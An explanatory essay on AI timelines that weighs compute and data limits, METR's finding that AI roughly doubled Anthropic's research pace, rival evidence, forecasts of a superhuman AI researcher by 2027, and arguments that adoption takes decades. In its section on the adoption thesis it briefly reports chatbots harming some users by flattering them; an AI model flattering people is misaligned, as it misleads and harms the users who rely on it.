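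Erdil had better evidence in 2025 for his claim that improved models were not making chips more productive. The industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) or equivalent, a figure that had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared. But in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, almost certainly faster than it added chips. Todd reports that the price of renting chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by about 30% in four months.

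Erdil defended these views in a 2025 interview with Patel, alongside Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he was founding a company to automate all work. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when engines were only one of many important changes. Patel asked why the abilities that models still lacked should take decades when so many had appeared in the previous ten years. Erdil replied that the earlier advances had each needed a huge increase in computing power, and that the world could afford only a few more increases of that size before AI took up a large share of the economy. Erdil has since moved his median for full automation to 2040, and Patel has shortened his timeline too.

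### Whether the inputs are slowing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The table shows how the 2.5-fold rate and some others would compound if they lasted five years.

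| What is growing | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, 2023 | about 6× | about 7,800× |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5× | about 98× |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | about 1,000× |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | about 2,100× |
| Computing power per dollar | about 1.4× | about 5× |

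The rate for 2023 reflects a one-off surge after ChatGPT, so it exaggerates the slowdown. The figure for agents comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Running an agent depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its raw speed, and newer chips have improved quickly in those respects. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow too.

OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's because OpenAI has taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

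The AI boom has used up other spare capacity in the same way. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now also take about half of available memory capacity, and expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, according to Android Authority. AI companies can still outbid phone makers, but because they already take about half of the memory supply, they can double their share only once more.

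Money may be the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers could not increase their share of it, total spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to quadruple every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

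The companies doing most of the building also need more outside money. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that have to borrow or sell shares depend more on investors' confidence, which fell in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported, and Reuters linked the sell-off to worries about financing and returns. But investors were still willing to fund AI's growth. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by going public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press.

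Shortages of electricity and building sites have not stopped construction so far. The largest AI data centre by power capacity is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

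The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The plans that Epoch AI listed in June 2026 would raise it to the equivalent of about 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but keeping to the trend would require more than five million. This is a mild slowdown, and developers can also spread work over several sites.

Local opposition could make the slowdown worse. On 3 November 2026, US voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire, and Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Companies can move to places with less opposition, but that takes time.

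Larger projects take longer to complete. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but building a data centre takes one to two years and getting a new chip factory running takes four to five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Investors also want to see returns from one round of spending before they pay for a much larger one. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The estimate is rough, and some companies build much faster than usual, such as xAI, which finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

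### Running out of text

Larger models also need more text. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and developers get the best results by increasing both at about the same rate. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore requires about ten times as much text.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this rule to a common design in which only a small part of the network works on each token. It estimates that the largest model developers could train in 2026 would ideally use about 400 trillion tokens, and one trained on a $140 billion system in 2028 would ideally use about 1,400 trillion. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, reported using 36 trillion and 40 trillion. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held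 about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030, but much of that text is of poor quality.

Developers can partly make up the shortage by reusing text. In one experiment, up to about five repetitions worked almost as well as new text, and up to 15 still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide half the data needed for the 2026 model. Epoch AI estimated that images, audio and video might triple the supply of data, though a model may learn less from an hour of video than from a good textbook.

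Reinforcement learning is a more promising substitute, because developers can generate endless problems with checkable answers. *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that this training might only bring out abilities a model already had from pretraining. The proofs of 2026 make that hard to believe about mathematics. But problems with checkable answers are scarce for work that depends on judgement, so the text shortage will probably matter most there.

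### What a slowdown does to forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that computing power limits how many they can run. If computing power grows more slowly, algorithms also improve more slowly, and the time horizon's growth rate falls in proportion. This assumption rules out an AI takeoff driven by software alone. If progress also depends on the number of human researchers, halving the growth rate of computing power cuts the horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%.

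Under OpenAI's own spending projections, its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. With these projections, the model has AI systems reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown begins. In a version of the model with diminishing returns to computing power, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

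The best systems seem to have reached a one-week horizon in November 2026. That is earlier than even the no-slowdown forecast, which used the older seven-month doubling time. The forecast with diminishing returns, which put that milestone in the 2030s, now looks wrong. But the rule that growth in horizons is proportional to growth in computing power may still be useful for estimating the effect of a future slowdown.

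The table applies that rule to the earlier projection, in which a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 grows to a working year. It assumes that fourfold growth in computing power would maintain the current doubling time and any slowdown would begin immediately. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold growth is 66% as fast as fourfold growth, and 1.4-fold growth is 24% as fast.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Current doubling time of 3.6 months | Current doubling time of seven months |
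|---|---|---|
| 4× | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 2.5× | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 1.4× | late 2033 | mid-2040 |

If the leading developers' growth slowed to the current rate for the whole industry, AI would reach a working year about one to two years later. The scenario in the last row would require spending to stop growing now, contrary to companies' plans. Even then, the wait would be about seven years at the faster doubling time. A sceptic who expects powerful AI to take several decades therefore needs another argument, such as the one about judgement.

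*Slowdown After 2028* projects that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If spending then levels off and only the chips improve, the next 2,000-fold increase will take until about 2050. If AI needs that second increase, a forecast of several decades is reasonable. A commenter expected chip production to keep expanding, which would raise growth after the slowdown from 1.4-fold to about 1.56-fold a year and shorten the wait from 22 years to about 17.

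### Whether better algorithms can compensate

Many people who expect powerful AI soon reply that algorithms will keep improving even if chips become scarce. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year, although their confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37. With computing power also growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold. If computing power grew only 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 4.9-fold, which is about 60% of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms slowed in the same proportion as computing power, the pace would fall to 24%.

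Erdil expects something closer to the lower figure, because many important improvements work only at large scale and researchers need a lot of computing power to find them. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster over the next decade without many more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that limited computing power would not prevent rapid gains from AI systems doing research.

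The record since 2024 appears to favour the optimists, but nobody has yet seen what happens when growth in the leading developers' computing power slows. Growth in new chip capacity fell sharply after 2023, yet the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. However, the leading developers' own computing power kept growing quickly, and reasoning models gave them a new way to use it.

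That may happen around the end of the decade, when they can no longer gain much share. The effects would be delayed, because developers need time to learn to use the chips they already have. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that a sharp slowdown by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032. If the horizon were still doubling as fast by then, the argument from limits would have failed. If its doubling time had lengthened roughly in proportion to the slowdown in computing power, and developers were still paying high prices for every chip they could get, the limit would be binding. Falling rental prices and idle chips would instead suggest that customers did not want much more AI at its current level of ability.

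## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If growth in computing power slows around the end of the decade, progress will depend more on better algorithms. Most people who expect superintelligence within a few years think AI itself will find many of these algorithms. Evidence published in November 2026 convinced several forecasters that AI could take over AI research in 2027, but critics think the forecasters are reading too much into it.

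### The feedback loop and its limits

AI systems already help researchers write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This help can produce better systems, which give more help. Progress accelerates if each round speeds up the next by enough.

Sceptics give three reasons to doubt that using AI to improve AI will lead to superintelligence. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. They also need computing power to test their ideas, however quickly AI writes the code. And a system could become superhuman at AI research while remaining mediocre at other work, so this process might never produce superintelligence.

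A short piece listed in METR's *Notes*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces a July 2026 paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *A* be the efficiency of the best algorithms, *L* the amount of research labour and *K* the computing power available for experiments. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*) / *A*^*b*

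Here *a* is the importance of labour relative to computing power, *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). Progress speeds up if *a* is larger than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller.

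Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sets *a* at 0.55 in a model of this kind. Nobody knows *b* precisely, but it can be roughly estimated from past progress. If a company doubled its research staff and quadrupled its experimental computing power every year, its combined research inputs would grow about 2.7-fold a year. If its algorithms improved at a steady 3.5-fold a year, the central estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, *b* would be about 0.8 and the loop would slow down. If they improved more than about sixfold a year, *b* would be below 0.55 and the loop would speed up. The confidence interval around the 3.5-fold estimate is wide enough to include both outcomes.

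The model also doesn't account for better algorithms making AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, which favours acceleration. Even a loop that would slow down on a fixed number of chips could make research much faster for as long as companies kept adding chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR looked for signs that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

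Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

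A slow period before October 2025 could also make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. However, Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with no change in that rate. This explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

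Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This roughly agrees with Anthropic's own estimates. The company's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the factor just below two, and METR calculated that one of its main indicators implied 1.97.

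METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

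New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its measures. Reasoning models arrived before October 2025, so their arrival alone doesn't explain the later change at Anthropic. But part of METR's comparison period predates reasoning models, which may have made the earlier rate look slow.

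Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for it are among the material that Anthropic redacted. According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not convince every reader even if Anthropic released it. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities.

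There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It controlled its own conclusions, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The result also surprised people who might have been expected to exaggerate it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

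METR did not find that AI was improving itself without human involvement. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the details of possible bottlenecks.

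### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in the company's own research, meaning that the whole process of developing a better model had not sped up much. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

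The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that he was describing AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and that he did not claim the process ran by itself.

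The two accounts may be compatible. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving its best one faster. AI's contribution may also have grown since DeepMind collected the data for its October report. Kavukcuoglu's remarks don't include a measurement, so they are weaker evidence of how fast DeepMind is progressing than the report is.

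OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected a smaller speed-up in overall progress, because research has many other bottlenecks.

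A second OpenAI report, in November, showed that agents helped more with some research tasks than others. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 worth of computing power a day.

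OpenAI's researchers also used coding tools far more without running many more experiments each. In a forum comment on the November data, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) puts the increase in use at about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. The commenter argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a similar effect, since its models are not far behind. The argument is reasonable, but the two companies may use AI differently, and a count of experiments doesn't show whether researchers are choosing better ones.

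Figures for code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher became more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. When code becomes easier to write, people write it for purposes that previously weren't worth the effort, so the average line may be worth less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the eightfold figure as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

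### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

In her calculation, progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, so algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. She estimates that they would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

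AI research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental computing power stays on its previous trend, doubling the rate of improvement requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers would need even more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten, though she is very uncertain.

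The table uses her method without this last adjustment. It assumes that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. Algorithms then account for about 47% of normal progress on a logarithmic scale, so an overall speed-up of *s* requires them to improve 1 + (*s* − 1)/0.47 times as fast as normal.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed if experimental compute is on trend | Labour needed if experimental compute is twice its trend |
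|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.7× | 1.3× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.4× | 1.7× |
| 1.9× | 2.9× | 8.4× | 4.2× |
| 3× | 5.2× | 27× | 14× |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up therefore corresponds to a tenfold range in how much AI helps researchers. In every row, doubling the computing power available for experiments halves the labour needed.

A tenfold increase in labour here means every researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. That is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was speeding up everything Anthropic's employees did by that much.

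Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

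Controlled evidence has given much lower figures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that METR's February 2026 study of software developers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, and models have improved since then. Even so, the top of that range is a tenth of the 12-fold figure.

### Tadepalli's critique

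Karthik Tadepalli, who doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, at first largely agreed with METR's findings. He had calculated that making researchers seven times faster would be enough to explain AI's share of the acceleration. He later found that figure implausible because of what it implies about how much a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI.

Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental computing power to losing its best models. The 98% figure assumes that working seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many people, since extra people add less than extra speed. One forty-ninth of the staff, or about 2%, would then get as much done with AI as the full staff would without it.

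OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question in the survey for its November *Research acceleration* report (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. A team that breaks even with 60% of its people must be working about 1.3 times as fast (1/√0.6). The answer about computing power also gives about 1.3, using Greenblatt's weights for labour and computing power. Tadepalli estimates that a gain of this size would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

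The survey probably understates the total help from AI, because researchers with GPT-5.2 would still get some help from it. It concerns OpenAI rather than Anthropic, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade away nearly half their colleagues. However, the answers about people and computing power imply almost the same speed-up, which is some reason to take them seriously. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher than 1.3, but far below seven.

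Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not in the amount used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power, because they have more ideas worth testing. If Anthropic did this, some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI came from extra chips. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental computing power relative to trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI gave no additional help. In his later post, he estimates that allowing for this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

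A speed-up that depends on extra computing power for experiments can't compound indefinitely, because that computing power can stay ahead of its old trend only if Anthropic keeps buying more chips or taking them from training and customers. The source of the speed-up therefore matters to a forecast, even if AI is the reason Anthropic ran more experiments and so deserves credit.

Tadepalli also argues that if better internal models gave companies a decisive advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Instead, its public models have nearly caught up over the past six months. This is weaker evidence, because public releases don't show how good each company's internal models are, and Google may have compensated with more computing power.

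The measurements in the table above are consistent with two very different explanations. If overall progress sped up 1.3 times and experimental computing power is at twice its trend, researchers need to be only 1.3 times faster, which is what Tadepalli infers from OpenAI's survey. If overall progress sped up about twofold and experimental computing power stayed on trend, they need to be roughly ten times faster, which is close to what Anthropic's staff report. METR's central estimate points to a large effect, but the public evidence doesn't rule out a small one. Figures for Anthropic's experimental computing power would help most to settle the question.

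### Why some forecasters moved to 2027

METR's assessment was the biggest single reason that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, greatly changed its forecast. The group considers an AI system a superhuman researcher if a company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

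Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, after excluding the acceleration that METR attributed to other causes. That is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
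| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to researchers per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they share much of their data. They rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's own data or both. For example, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Extending that trend to nearly 100% assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

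The full model's date also depends heavily on METR's figure being right. The forecasters simulated progress under many combinations of assumptions and kept only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which treats the speed-up as certain. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. If a forecaster trusted that 4%, evidence ten times more likely if the speed-up was real than if it was not would raise the chance only to about 29%. The forecasters could reasonably say that the surprise exposed a fault in their model. They have looked for one, without reaching strong conclusions. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May gave a later date.

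Cotra's reasoning is similar but less formal. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, the more capable systems that follow should speed it up further, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation requires AI's help to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. The simple model at the start of this section allows for this but doesn't show that it will happen, and one year of data from one company is too little to measure it.

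### From AI research to everything else

Lifland and colleagues put a 35% to 65% chance on AI outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This forecast needs the additional assumption that once AI surpasses people at AI research, it will soon surpass them at other work. In their model, faster AI research also brings that second milestone closer.

Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment doesn't test whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to superintelligence, and people with long timelines usually dispute that it would. A sceptic could accept that Anthropic's progress has doubled, that AI caused most of the increase and that a superhuman AI researcher will exist in 2027, and still expect superintelligence to take decades.

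If AI research is producing more general ability, scores on messy work outside AI research should also rise faster than they used to. The index METR used doesn't help much in testing this, because it consists of benchmarks with clear answers. Claude's average on Epoch AI's staff tasks rose between October and November, which is an early hint that scores on messy work might be rising faster, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. But Epoch's staff are AI researchers and analysts, so these tests can't show whether the gains reach law, medicine or management.

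## The argument that adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI research produces systems that are as good at law, medicine and management as they are at mathematics, the economy would still take decades to change much. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations could rearrange their work. Their argument doesn't depend on language models lacking some ability or on chips running short.

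### Where the delays come from

In slides presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan uses software as an example and lists a measure of progress and some causes of delay for each stage between invention and diffusion.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
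| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps workers | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The stages also depend on each other, because developers improve a product by seeing how people use it. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. Privacy rules and trade secrets limit how much of that learning developers can pool.

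Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for caution is the failure of a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors had already spotted.

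Benchmarks can hide problems that slow adoption. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not part of a lawyer's job. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that it is easy to test whether AI can sort legal requests by topic, because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to test because there is no single correct answer, yet automating it would change the profession far more.

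Narayanan added evidence about reliability in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

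### What happened when factories got electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economist Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about twenty more years to reach half. Productivity gains were also slow to appear.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines. Many owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor and saved little. The large gains came when they gave up the shafts and belts. Electricity could take power wherever it was needed, so owners could arrange machines in the order they were used. They also had to change how they trained, hired and managed workers, and could only learn how by experimenting.

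Narayanan thinks companies that try to use AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees are repeating the owners' mistake. The history shows that a much better technology can be slow to bring benefits if organisations stay the same, but not that AI will take forty years. A factory owner needed new machines and often a new building, and had good reason to wait until the old ones wore out, whereas a law firm can reorganise without either. AI may also be able to help companies work out how to reorganise, which electric motors couldn't do for factories.

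### What the thesis predicts

Some readers became more sympathetic to the thesis in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor said in their guide, published the following month, that this was a misunderstanding. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their thesis.

They also corrected the impression that "normal" means unimportant or predictable. They expect AI to have profound effects, and think these are harder to foresee than technical progress. For example, most observers were surprised when chatbots harmed some users by flattering them, and the widely predicted flood of AI election manipulation did not arrive. They don't consider themselves AI sceptics. They say their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap so little that a reader can accept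 one and reject the other.

If news about models can't test the thesis, the pair's own framework points to economic statistics as a test. But these will take years to settle the question, because both sides expect modest effects at first.

In 2026 they kept the main claim but added a condition. Narayanan said in his keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He thinks self-improvement could happen in a laboratory without putting people out of work, because many obstacles lie outside it. For example, testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He also thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as people gradually remove these obstacles.

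In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study such obstacles. They criticise people who point to slow clinical trials without investigating further. They want to know, for example, whether regulators could accept computer simulations in place of some tests. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on political choices, so predicting that adoption will take decades means predicting what governments will do as well as how technology will develop.

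### Why automating most of a job may not be enough

Economists call a step that limits the output of a whole process a weak link. Suppose AI does 90% of a job instantly, and the remaining 10% takes a worker as long as before. Even if she spends all her freed time on that 10%, she can produce at most ten times as much. More generally, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, her output is multiplied by:

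1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Output if AI makes it ten times as fast | Output if AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

The first row is roughly Narayanan's view of software engineering. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work before AI. Engineers also have to decide what to build, then test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) call this a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, and say that AI compresses the middle.

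Recent evidence fits this well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). If coding is a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the formula gives a 27% rise in output. The close match is partly luck, since 180% is the top of a range and releases vary a lot in size. Downloads didn't keep pace with the extra activity either, so some of the extra software may have been of little use. But release counts could also miss some of AI's benefits. Narayanan himself speculates that companies will increasingly make custom software for their own use, and much of that would never be released.

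Weak links don't guarantee slow growth. If output per worker rose tenfold over ten years, it would be growing by about 26% a year, far faster than in any large economy in history. The limit also rises steeply when AI can do nearly all of the job, as the last row of the table shows, and disappears if AI can do all of it. Effects will remain gradual only if people keep a substantial share of the work for a long time.

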